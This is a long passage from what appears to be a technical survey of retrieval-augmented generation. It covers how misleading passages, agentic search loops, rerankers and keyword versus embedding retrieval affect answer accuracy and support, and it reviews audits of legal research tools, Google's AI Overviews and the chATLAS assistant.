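Most of these studies measured only whether answers were correct. The exception was Leto and colleagues, who also checked whether the cited passages backed each statement. Luo and colleagues allowed the reply "Not answerable" but graded it as an error, so their scores combine abstentions with wrong answers. Ghaffari and colleagues traced each of GPT-4o's errors to a decoy but did not check whether the passages supported its answers.

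Whether the prompt supports an answer copied from a distractor depends on what the distractor says. If a misprinted notice in the prompt gives the wrong date for Eastbrook Library, an answer that copies the date is wrong but supported. If the prompt instead contains a true notice that Westbrook Library stopped on 1 June 2019, an answer that gives that date for Eastbrook is wrong and unsupported. Checking whether the prompt supports the answer would catch only the second error.

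In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared these two cases directly. For each of 959 multiple-choice questions, they prepared a gold passage, a false passage and a true passage about a different entity, time or place. The false and true passages pointed to the same wrong option. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, with a true passage that gives the figure for 2016. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly without passages, and averages results from six openly available models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

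| Passages in the prompt | Chose the wrong option they point to | Do the passages back it? |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 29.3% | No |
| False | 75.4% | Yes |
| True, but about something else, plus gold | 0.9% | No |
| False, plus gold | 21.0% | Yes, but the gold passage contradicts it |

Adding the gold passage almost eliminated the unsupported errors, which is a strong argument for improving evidence recall, but many of the supported errors remained. The models already knew the right answers to these questions, so they might be easier to mislead about a private store.

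Order mattered far more here than in the tests with ordinary search results. The false passage misled the models in 3.9% of cases when the gold passage came first, and in 38.1% when the false passage came first. The question preceded the passages in these prompts, so the first passage was next to it. Cuconasu and colleagues put the question last and found the last position strongest. Closeness to the question could explain both results, but neither study tested this by moving the question.

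When asked directly, the models recognised that a true passage was about something else in only 62.4% of cases, although every passage stated its subject. Even when they recognised this, they chose the wrong option 20.3% of the time if they had no other passage. An instruction to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain roughly halved these errors, mainly because the models abstained much more. It also lowered accuracy when the gold passage was present.

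Such an instruction does not address false passages, because the misprinted notice is relevant to the question. A reranker that scores relevance would not rank it below the March notice for being false either, and may rank it higher because only the misprinted notice names Eastbrook Library. The library would have to correct the stored notice or give the reranker other information, such as which notice is newer.

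## Tests of models that can search more than once

A model that writes its own queries can make up for a bad ranking by searching again in different words. On one set of hard research questions, a keyword search for the full question returned 1% of the evidence in its top five results. GPT-5 found 62% with the same keyword method by making 23 searches per question. Each round of searching takes time and tokens, and better ranking still raises accuracy, often using fewer resources than extra reasoning does. Several 2026 studies argue that such models don't need embeddings, but the strongest results for keyword search come from agents that also had better tools.

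### The search loop

A pipeline follows steps its designer fixed in advance, whereas in an agent, as Tang and colleagues define it, the model decides while it runs whether to search, what to search for and how often. It adds each set of results to its prompt, then writes either another query or the answer. If the library's first search returned only the fee notice, an agent could search for "overdue books free", and even a keyword search would find the March notice.

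Some questions need several searches, however good the ranking is. In *SoK*, a survey of agents that can search more than once, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out that a later query may depend on an earlier result. For example, to find out who ran a library when it ended late fees, an agent first needs to find the date.

If every search had the same independent chance p of finding a missing passage, the chance of finding it within n searches would be

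1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, ten independent searches would find it 89% of the time. Real searches are not independent, because the agent bases each query on what it has already read. An agent that came across Westbrook Library's notice of 1 June 2019 might spend its next searches on "June 2019 late fees" and keep missing the right notice.

Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, saw this in the logs of their search agent. Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for a wrong candidate, while GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and return to the clues in the question. Opus answered 69.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 83.1% for GPT-5.5. Opus also made 9 tool calls per question while GPT-5.5 made 19, so part of the gap in accuracy may come from Opus stopping too soon.

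Cost grows faster than the number of searches, because the agent processes its whole history again in every round. If each search adds r tokens, n searches require about

r × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens of input. Five results of 512 tokens each make r = 2,560, so 14 searches come to about 270,000 tokens. Most of these are repeats, and a server that caches its intermediate results can process them cheaply.

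### A fixed store for research questions

Agents that search the live web are hard to compare because the results change and the search company's ranking method is secret. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore built *BrowseComp-Plus*, which pairs 830 questions from an earlier web test with a fixed collection of documents. OpenAI's o3 model was given the answers and searched for pages that supported them. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages covered every clue. To add distractors, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected the web results for each. The collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question.

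Each search returns five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens. The table compares BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Evidence recall here is the share of evidence documents that the agent retrieved over all its searches.

| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, embeddings | Evidence recall, BM25 | Evidence recall, embeddings | Searches, BM25 / embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 79.0% | 23.2 / 21.7 |
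| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 16.4% | 36.9% | 10.4 / 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 23.0% | 50.8% | 11.2 / 10.2 |

A single search with the full question as the query found 1.2% of the evidence documents with BM25 and 14.5% with embeddings. Repeated searches found much of the evidence that the single search missed, but agents with the weaker ranking searched more and still found less. When Chen and colleagues put all the evidence documents into GPT-4.1's prompt, its accuracy rose to 93.5%, so most of its errors had come from missing evidence.

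Better ranking also raised the share of cited documents that were labelled as evidence, from 37% to 59% for GPT-4.1 and from 72% to 83% for GPT-5. This share is the benchmark's closest thing to a measure of unsupported output.

### Better ranking or more reasoning

A designer can spend extra computing on reranking each set of results or on letting the agent reason and search for longer. In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin compared these options on BrowseComp-Plus. Their agents used OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort. The same model, set to low effort, also reranked the top 10, 20 or 50 results from embedding search as a list and passed five of them to the agent.

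They measured cost with a formula they call effective token cost:

ETC = uncached input + α × cached input + β × output

The weight α is below 1 because cached tokens take little computing, and β is above 1 because writing a token takes longer than reading one. The paper tests values of 0.1 to 0.5 for α and 3 to 7 for β. The table uses the middle values, α = 0.3 and β = 5, to convert the paper's token counts into effective tokens per question. Each cell gives accuracy, then effective tokens in thousands. Effective token counts are comparable only within one model, because the larger model needs more computing per token.

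| Agent and effort | No reranking | 10 candidates | 20 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20b, low | 17.3% / 10 | 19.6% / 30 | 23.0% / 41 | 25.7% / 138 |
| 20b, medium | 35.6% / 152 | 39.0% / 250 | 43.4% / 325 | 49.1% / 867 |
| 20b, high | 41.4% / 649 | 48.3% / 1,110 | 52.7% / 947 | 56.0% / 2,291 |
| 120b, low | 28.2% / 12 | 31.8% / 33 | 36.9% / 47 | 42.7% / 158 |
| 120b, medium | 40.4% / 103 | 48.7% / 186 | 54.0% / 241 | 58.0% / 691 |
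| 120b, high | 51.2% / 1,286 | 54.7% / 1,423 | 59.0% / 1,497 | 63.4% / 2,378 |

At medium effort, reranking 20 candidates raised the larger model's accuracy to 54.0%. High effort without reranking reached 51.2% at more than five times the cost. Five repeats of the reranked set-up averaged 52.3%, so the two options are about equally accurate and the gap between them may be due to chance.

The saving from reranking depends on how much of the input is cached. At high effort, the larger model's prompts reached their length limit, so the software cut off old text, and almost none of the input came from the cache afterwards. If 95% of the larger model's input had been cached, as it was for the smaller model, high effort would have used about 465,000 effective tokens, and reranking would have saved half of them instead of four-fifths. For the smaller model, reranking 20 candidates at medium effort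 also uses half as many effective tokens as high effort alone, but the saving shrinks to about a sixth if α is 0.1.

Going from 20 to 50 candidates improves accuracy less for the added computing. For the larger model at medium effort, it nearly triples the computing and raises accuracy by four points. A small cross-encoder needs less computing than the list reranker. With the 20b agent at medium effort and 20 candidates, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B gave 43.1% accuracy using the equivalent of about 193,000 tokens. This total counts each of the reranker's tokens as 0.32 tokens, based on the paper's estimate of the computing they need. The list reranker gave 43.4% using 325,000.

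Reranking reduced the number of searches by at most about 12%, so the agents mostly gained by getting better results from each search.

### Rerankers trained for agents

*Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* presents RubricRanker, an 8-billion-parameter model that selects a set of documents instead of scoring each one. For each training query, a language model wrote a checklist with items such as whether the documents repeat one another and whether their sources are reliable. RubricRanker learned to choose sets that met the checklist, and it does not need a checklist when in use.

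The test agent, Dr-Tulu-8B, searched Google and received a selection from the top 30 results. Its answers to four sets of research questions scored an average of 54.0 without reranking, 57.1 with an ordinary cross-encoder of 550 million parameters and 60.1 with RubricRanker. Most of the gain over no reranking came from WebWalkerQA, where the score rose from 44.5 to 58.0. The training data included queries the same agent had written for a related collection, which probably helped.

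Adding candidates stopped improving RubricRanker's results at about 30 on WebWalkerQA and about 40 on HotpotQA, but only the WebWalkerQA test used an agent. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin's agents were still improving at 50 candidates with a reranker that processed 20 documents at a time. The limit may therefore come from RubricRanker's longer prompt and not apply to agents in general.

With RubricRanker, the agent made 2.9 searches per question on health questions, compared with 3.2 and 3.4 with two other rerankers. The paper describes this as lower latency, but its main results report the number of searches, not the time taken. The compute formula for rerankers gives about 1.9 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model to process 30 documents of 500 tokens on one A100, and about 0.7 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model such as RankT5. RubricRanker would therefore add roughly three seconds of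 reranking per question to save 0.3 searches, which reduces total time only if a search round takes more than about 11 seconds.

Other rerankers often increased the number of searches. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval*, tested seven existing rerankers with the same agent on 200 research questions. The table shows four of these rerankers.

| Reranker | Search rounds | Different documents used | Answer score |
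|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.49 | 20.9 | 67.1 |
| MonoT5 | 4.31 | 20.4 | 70.3 |
| ReasonRank | 4.30 | 20.3 | 68.4 |
| SetR | 4.73 | 29.2 | 70.5 |
| Rank4Gen | 5.01 | 12.1 | 68.3 |

All seven improved the answers, but only MonoT5 and ReasonRank reduced the number of search rounds. Rank4Gen kept the fewest documents, and the agent needed the most rounds with it, perhaps because it had to search again for what Rank4Gen had left out.

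Jiang and colleagues also scored the selected documents after each round, and the scores fell from round to round with every reranker. They attribute this to agents searching broadly at first and later looking for specific missing facts, which fewer documents contain. The scoring probably exaggerates the fall. Jiang and colleagues compared each round's documents with everything the full answer needs, so a search that finds the missing fact still scores low. The later scores also come only from questions that take many rounds, which are likely to be harder.

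### Do agents still need embeddings?

The argument for keyword search is that an agent can try again. BM25 fails when a question and a passage use different words, but the agent can guess other words or pick them up from the results. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) goes further and lets agents search the raw files without an index.

For single searches, the better method depends on the task. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) ran 1,000 queries on each of four stores of 10,000 documents. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result, or 0 if none is in the top ten, and a method's score is the average across queries.

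| Task | Keywords | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Finding code from a description | 0.290 | 0.914 |
| Web queries | 0.404 | 0.523 |
| Questions with several steps | 0.549 | 0.495 |
| Science questions | 0.815 | 0.614 |

The study did not split long documents before embedding them, which put embeddings at a disadvantage.

Hsu and colleagues report the strongest result for agents. Their agent, Pi-Serini, uses BM25 to fetch up to 1,000 documents per search, shows the model five excerpts, and lets it browse further down the list or open a document. With GPT-5, it answered 74.6% of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, at a total cost of $95. The original embedding agent, also using GPT-5, answered 73.0% correctly and cost $361.

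Much of the improvement over earlier BM25 results came from two settings. Hsu and colleagues raised k₁, which controls how much repeating a word adds to a document's score, from 0.9 to 25, and b, the length penalty, from 0.4 to 1. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word then count 7.4 times as much as one, instead of 1.7 times. This suits documents of 5,000 words, in which a single mention means little. On 100 questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 64% to 82%. They tuned the settings on questions from the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

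The comparison with embeddings is uneven because the embedding agent could neither browse nor open documents. Chen and colleagues found that adding only a tool for opening documents raised GPT-4.1's accuracy with embeddings from 35.4% to 43.6%. Hsu and colleagues report that Pi-Serini with GPT-5 "surfaced" 90.5% of the evidence, against 79.0% for the embedding agent. But the 90.5% includes evidence documents anywhere in lists of up to 1,000 results, most of which the model never saw. The model saw excerpts from only 62.7% of the evidence documents. Running Pi-Serini with embeddings in place of BM25 would give a fairer comparison, but Hsu and colleagues did not try it.

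The original BrowseComp-Plus comparison has the opposite bias. BM25 matched words anywhere in a document, but the agent saw only the first 512 tokens, which might not include the matching words. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (Meng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem by splitting the store into 2.8 million passages. It tested five retrieval methods with two open models, and BM25 did best in most cases, reaching 57.2% with gpt-oss-20b.

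They attribute this to agents writing queries like those typed into a web search engine, with keywords and quoted phrases, whereas most neural rankers learn from full questions. Turning the agents' queries into questions significantly improved the neural methods. In *SAGE: Benchmarking and Improving Retrieval for Deep Research Agents* (2026), Hu, Zhao and colleagues also found that BM25 outperformed embeddings with agents that write keyword-style queries. Their benchmark is unrelated to the earlier system called *SAGE*.

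A system that retrieves passages without embeddings can still use a neural model to rank them. When Meng and colleagues added a 3-billion-parameter reranker to BM25, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 68.9%.

Evidence for plain file search is weaker. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, gave agents 116 questions about long chat histories. The agents searched with either embeddings or grep, a command that finds text matching a pattern. When results went straight into the prompt, grep scored 2 to 23 points higher in all ten combinations of model and agent software. When results went into a file that the agent had to open, embeddings scored higher in five of the ten.

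The grep runs in Chronos, one of the four agent programs, began with 15 results from an embedding search, so they didn't test grep alone. Results for the same settings also differ between the paper's two experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code scored 76.7% in one and 94.0% in the other. In Chronos, grep led embeddings by 9.5 points in the first experiment and trailed by 2.5 in the second. These differences are too large for the study to establish which method is better. In *Keyword search is all you need* (2026), a keyword agent scored slightly below an ordinary embedding pipeline, averaging more than 88% of its scores.

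Keyword search did better with a larger store in the one direct test of the common assumption that it works only for small ones. Chen and colleagues enlarged their store to 9.8 million documents, about 98 times its original size (they report 10 times). With Qwen3-32B as the agent, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25 and fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with embeddings. This agent made about one search per question and rarely succeeded, so the result may not hold for better agents.

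Size matters more for grep, which must read all the text for every search. A drive that reads 5 gigabytes a second would take about 0.6 seconds to read the BrowseComp-Plus documents, which total about 3.2 gigabytes. A store 100 times as large would take over a minute per search. Hsu and colleagues object that file search assumes someone has already narrowed the store to a manageable set of files.

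For long web documents, a designer can start with well-tuned BM25 and a reranker. Dropping embeddings looks risky for code, or for an agent with time for only one or two searches.

### What the tests say about time

Most of these studies report tokens, searches or dollars. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin report seconds per question, but they divided the total running time by the number of questions while running up to 32 at once. For the 120b agent, the result was 9.0 seconds at medium effort, 16.3 with 20 reranked candidates and 184.7 at high effort without reranking. If 32 questions were always running, the average question took 32 times as long, or almost nine minutes with reranking and over an hour and a half at high effort. A user with the server to themselves would wait less.

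At high effort, reranking 50 candidates lowered the time from 184.7 seconds to 150.7 seconds. However, the reranked runs used two graphics processors and the other runs used one, so reranking did not save computing time.

Hsu and colleagues tested a time limit that ended each run after 300 seconds. After 210 seconds, their system blocked the agent's tools and told it to answer. GPT-5.4 got 82 of 100 questions right under this limit and 83 when it had an hour. It got 76 right with a cap of 100 steps and no such warning, apparently because some runs ended without an answer.

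With five minutes available, ranking can be much slower than in an ordinary pipeline. If an agent makes 14 searches and reranks for one second after each, reranking takes less than 5% of its time. At *RAGMark*'s speed of about 2 milliseconds per passage, a small cross-encoder can score about 500 candidates in one second.

None of these studies tested a limit of a few seconds, which is how soon a visitor to the library's website would expect an answer. The nearest evidence is from the low-effort runs, in which the 120b agent made only about two searches per question. Reranking 50 candidates raised its accuracy by half, from 28.2% to 42.7%. The gain was a quarter at high effort, where the agent made about 25 searches and so had more chances to find the evidence. But the list reranker made the low-effort runs take 19 times as long, so a system that must answer in a few seconds would need a much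 faster reranker.

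## Observations of deployed systems

The experiments described so far controlled the store, the ranking or the prompt. Audits of working products test all three together, and have found false or unsupported statements in between a sixth and about half of the answers. Outside auditors can rarely see the ranked list or the prompt, so they usually can't tell whether the ranking or the generator caused an error. Developers who keep logs can tell, and a few have published their findings.

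### Legal research tools

The most detailed audit, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), put 202 questions to each of three research tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers. The researchers registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't favour ones that made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that differs between courts or has changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

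Magesh and colleagues ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand:

- An accurate answer is correct and cites sources that support it.
- An incomplete answer is a refusal, or is correct but lacks citations for its main claims.
- A hallucinated answer contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support the claim.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
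|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

Another grader, using only the written rules, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the first grade on 85.4% of them. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43% of the questions, so the legal tools did better than a general model answering from memory.

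Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI only because it left so many answers incomplete. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate is 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and made errors at the same rate per word as before, its hallucination rate across all answers would have been about 26% instead of 17%. Length could explain about half of the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw.

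Magesh and colleagues count some answers as hallucinated even when the cited source supports them. In a trial run, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited a real case that described the old standard. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

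The results describe old products. The tests were already a year old when Magesh and colleagues published the study in a journal in April 2025, and LexisNexis had by then released a second version of its tool. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for this reason. The questions were also meant to be hard, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use.

### How many of the legal errors came from retrieval

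The three tools list the documents they retrieved, but not the text that went into the prompt. Magesh and colleagues compared these lists with the answers to infer the likely causes of hallucinations. The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinated answers attributed to each cause, and an answer can have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
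| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The answer relied on a source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The generator made a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The generator accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Some searches failed because similar words have different legal meanings. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Other searches required legal reasoning before they began. When asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law.

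One Westlaw answer wrongly stated that a court had recognised the full rights of users of the virtual world Second Life to the digital content they created. The passage it cited attributes that position to the company being sued. The error clearly came from the generator, and better ranking would not have helped because the system had already retrieved the right passage.

Missed sources contributed to hallucinations on about 8% of the 202 questions for Lexis+ AI, 7% for Westlaw and 6% for Ask Practical Law AI. Reasoning errors contributed on about 5%, 20% and 8%, respectively. By this estimate, Westlaw's search was no worse than the others, and its higher hallucination rate came mainly from how the generator used the results. Each percentage point is only about two questions, so the small differences mean little.

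When an answer relied on an inapplicable source, it is harder to tell whether retrieval or generation caused the error. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines. Magesh and colleagues could not tell whether the excerpt in the prompt left out the key information or the generator failed to use it. If retrieval caused all such errors, and none occurred in answers that also missed sources, retrieval would have contributed to 85% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers. If retrieval caused none of them, the figure would be 47%. For Westlaw, the range is 20% to 43%.

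The breakdown also leaves out searches that ended in a refusal. Many of Ask Practical Law AI's incomplete answers occurred because it draws only on articles by the publisher's lawyers, not on court decisions or statutes. Better ranking could not have found documents that were missing from the store.

### Google's AI Overviews

A newer audit suggests that answers can become more accurate while their sources support them less often. Oumi, an AI start-up, tested the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. The Miami Herald reports that *The New York Times* requested the audit, which used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy. Oumi ran the searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

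The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support. The last column combines the two measurements.

| Test | Correct answers | Correct answers not fully supported by the links | Correct and supported, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 85% | 37% | 54% |
| February 2026 | 91% | 56% | 40% |

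Accuracy rose by 6 points, but the share of answers that were both correct and confirmed by the links fell by 14 points, which an accuracy test alone would not have detected.

The audit can't establish what caused the change. Gemini 3 may have answered more questions from memory, as models in the laboratory tests did when the search failed. The search may have returned worse pages, or Google may have changed how it chooses which links to display. A page that supported the answer could also have been in the prompt without being linked.

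Google says the study has "serious holes", The Decoder reports. SimpleQA's questions are not a sample of what people type into Google, which is one reason for caution. The study also found that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sites. Facebook appeared in 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones, a gap too small to explain many of the errors.

### Unsupported statements when the source is in the prompt

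Collections of annotated answers give auditors the exact text the generator received, which commercial products hide. RAGTruth, published in 2024, covers three tasks: answering questions from passages, summarising documents and turning structured data into prose. Human annotators marked the words in each answer that the source does not support.

One example is a generated summary in which a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supports the possible 15-year sentence but not the arrest date.

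*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports that 34.9% of the 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test set are faulty, meaning they have at least one marked span. Better ranking can't prevent the errors a generator makes when it summarises a document, because the document is already in the prompt and there is nothing to rank. In the earlier formula for the unsupported rate, these errors belong to u₁, the rate that remains when the evidence has reached the prompt.

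The worked example for that formula assumed a u₁ of 5%, and RAGTruth's rate is seven times as high. Much of the difference could come from the length of the answers. Those that Mulakkayala and colleagues studied in detail contained nearly nine factual claims each. If each of nine claims has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, 37% of answers will contain at least one unsupported claim. The library's answer, "1 March 2024", is a single claim, so the generator has much less opportunity to add unsupported material. Newer models may also do better than those in a collection from 2024.

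### How the count depends on the judge

Marking answers by hand is slow, so many researchers have a language model do it. Mulakkayala and colleagues show how much the choice of model can matter. They started with 916 RAGTruth answers that an automatic detector had flagged, and split them into 7,926 claims. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then estimated whether the source supported each claim:

P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

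The program repaired every claim that scored below 0.5. One version deleted these claims, another tried to replace them with text from the source, and a third tried to rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a check, the program used a simpler repair or deleted the claim.

Three models then judged the same answers before and after repair. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each judge found unsupported content. The last column covers the 176 answers in which human annotators had marked nothing.

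| Judge | Before repair | After deletion | After rewriting | Reduction from rewriting | Human-approved answers the judge also approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 28.4 points | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 70.5 | 20.9 points | 21.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 1.5 points | 2.3% |

The human annotators had marked unsupported text in 80.8% of the answers before repair. All three judges gave higher figures, and Gemma failed almost every answer. A single unsupported span fails an answer, so a strict judge may still fail one after the program has repaired most of its claims. The reduction measured by Qwen may be overstated because Qwen also chose which claims to repair.

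Human annotators may have missed some unsupported statements, so the judges could be right about some of the answers that people approved. But the judges agreed poorly with one another, so they can't all be accurate. All three still found the fewest unsupported answers with deletion and the most with rewriting. An automatic judge is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for estimating how often either one fails. If the library changed judges between two tests, its measured rate of unsupported answers could rise or fall by 30 points even if the answers stayed the same.

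A low unsupported rate can also hide a loss of useful content. A system could reach a rate of zero by deleting every answer. Deletion kept only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. The program edited 83.5% of the answers that people had approved, because people had not marked most of the claims it flagged. But keeping more text is not always better. In one case, the program replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence from the source about its menu, and this still counted as retained text.

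Mulakkayala and colleagues did not report how long the repairs took. Checking nine claims separately against a 500-token source with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 2.3 seconds on one A100, according to the compute formula for rerankers. That is far longer than the library's 100 milliseconds, although the check would run after generation and software could reuse some of the work between claims.

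### What developers find in their logs

Logs can show a developer where an answer went wrong, through four checks in order:

1. Does the store contain the evidence?
2. Did the first stage include it among the candidates?
3. Did it reach the prompt?
4. Does the answer agree with it?

Auditors of commercial products can sometimes make the first and last checks, but usually not the two in the middle, which distinguish first-stage errors from reranking errors.

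In *Your RAG Pipeline Is Slow Because You’re Sending Entire Pages*, Maguire (2026) investigated a documentation search that used vector search, a reranker and GPT-4.1-mini, and took 18 to 25 seconds or more per query. For one query, five of the eight passages came from the same page, and the prompt contained about 19,700 tokens. After Maguire limited the system to one passage per page, three passages and 12,266 tokens remained.

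Judging by the same logs, the delay probably had a larger cause than the repeated page, which Maguire presents as the main one. The system called the language model three times per query, and one of the other calls received about 62,860 tokens. Removing the repeated passages saved about 7,400 tokens, or 9% of the combined total for that call and the one that contained the repeats. A cache meant to reuse answers to similar questions also almost never worked. Maguire reports that the delay fell "significantly" but gives no new time, so the case is better evidence that counting tokens and calls is useful than of how much delay the repeated passages caused.

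Allowing only one passage per page could also remove evidence. If the library's page described the end of late fees in one passage and gave the date in the next, the system would keep only one of them. Maguire suggests allowing two passages per page for pages like this.

InfoQ's *Why Vector Search Alone Isn't Enough* describes a company search that confuses instructions for enabling a software feature with instructions for disabling it. The two documents differ by only a few words, so their embeddings are almost identical. The article recommends adding keyword search and merging the results by reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only each result's rank. Its example uses demonstration data, and it reports no measurements from a working system.

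The fix can be fragile, as the article's own figures show. For a query about rolling back version 3.2 of a program, the correct document ranks first by keywords and third by embeddings, for a fused score of 0.0323. Instructions for the opposite operation, rolling the version out, score 0.0320. The two would tie if the correct document fell to fourth in the embedding list, and the article describes the embedding order of such similar documents as close to noise. Both documents would probably reach the prompt anyway, and the generator would have to choose between them.

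Egan and colleagues measured the benefit of fusion for chATLAS, the assistant for physicists at CERN, which has been in continuous use since April 2024. They scored each test question by the position r of the correct document among N results:

score = 1 − (r − 1)/N

A missing document scores zero. Sorting the keyword and embedding results together by raw score, which works poorly because the scales differ, gave an average score of about 50%. Reciprocal rank fusion raised the average to 65%. Adding a commercial cross-encoder raised it to about 71%, but Egan and colleagues left the cross-encoder out because they considered it too slow for interactive use.

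The chATLAS team does not say how long the cross-encoder took. By default, chATLAS retrieves up to 35 passages from its five sources. The small cross-encoder in *RAGMark* would need about 70 milliseconds to score that many, though it might be less accurate on physics documents. The team also tested having a second model check each answer and trigger a new one if the quality was low. This corrected more than 15% of the wrong answers in their tests, but they left it out as well because it added delay and complexity.

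A database's default settings can cause searches to miss passages without any error message. chATLAS searches about 14% of the clusters in its cluster index, whereas the database's default is to search only one. Searches with the default would be faster but would miss more passages.

The chATLAS log of user questions shows failures that better ranking could not have fixed. One user asked how many ATLAS Weeks, the collaboration's regular meetings, there had been. The assistant answered that there had been two, in 2001 and 2002, because the search had found two old wiki pages. There have been hundreds, but the records are in a calendar system that chATLAS cannot query. Another user asked what a trigger code meant, and the assistant answered confidently although the retrieved documents did not explain it. However, when someone asked who coordinated a particular group, the assistant replied that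 the documents did not name the person and suggested where to look.

Egan and colleagues selected these examples and do not report an overall error rate for the questions in the log. User votes on the answers are a poor substitute for an error rate. Two users asked almost the same question about detector coordinates and received answers of similar quality, but one voted the answer up and the other voted it down. Another user voted down an explanation that the developers considered accurate. Few users vote, and those who do may not notice when the documents do not support a confident answer.
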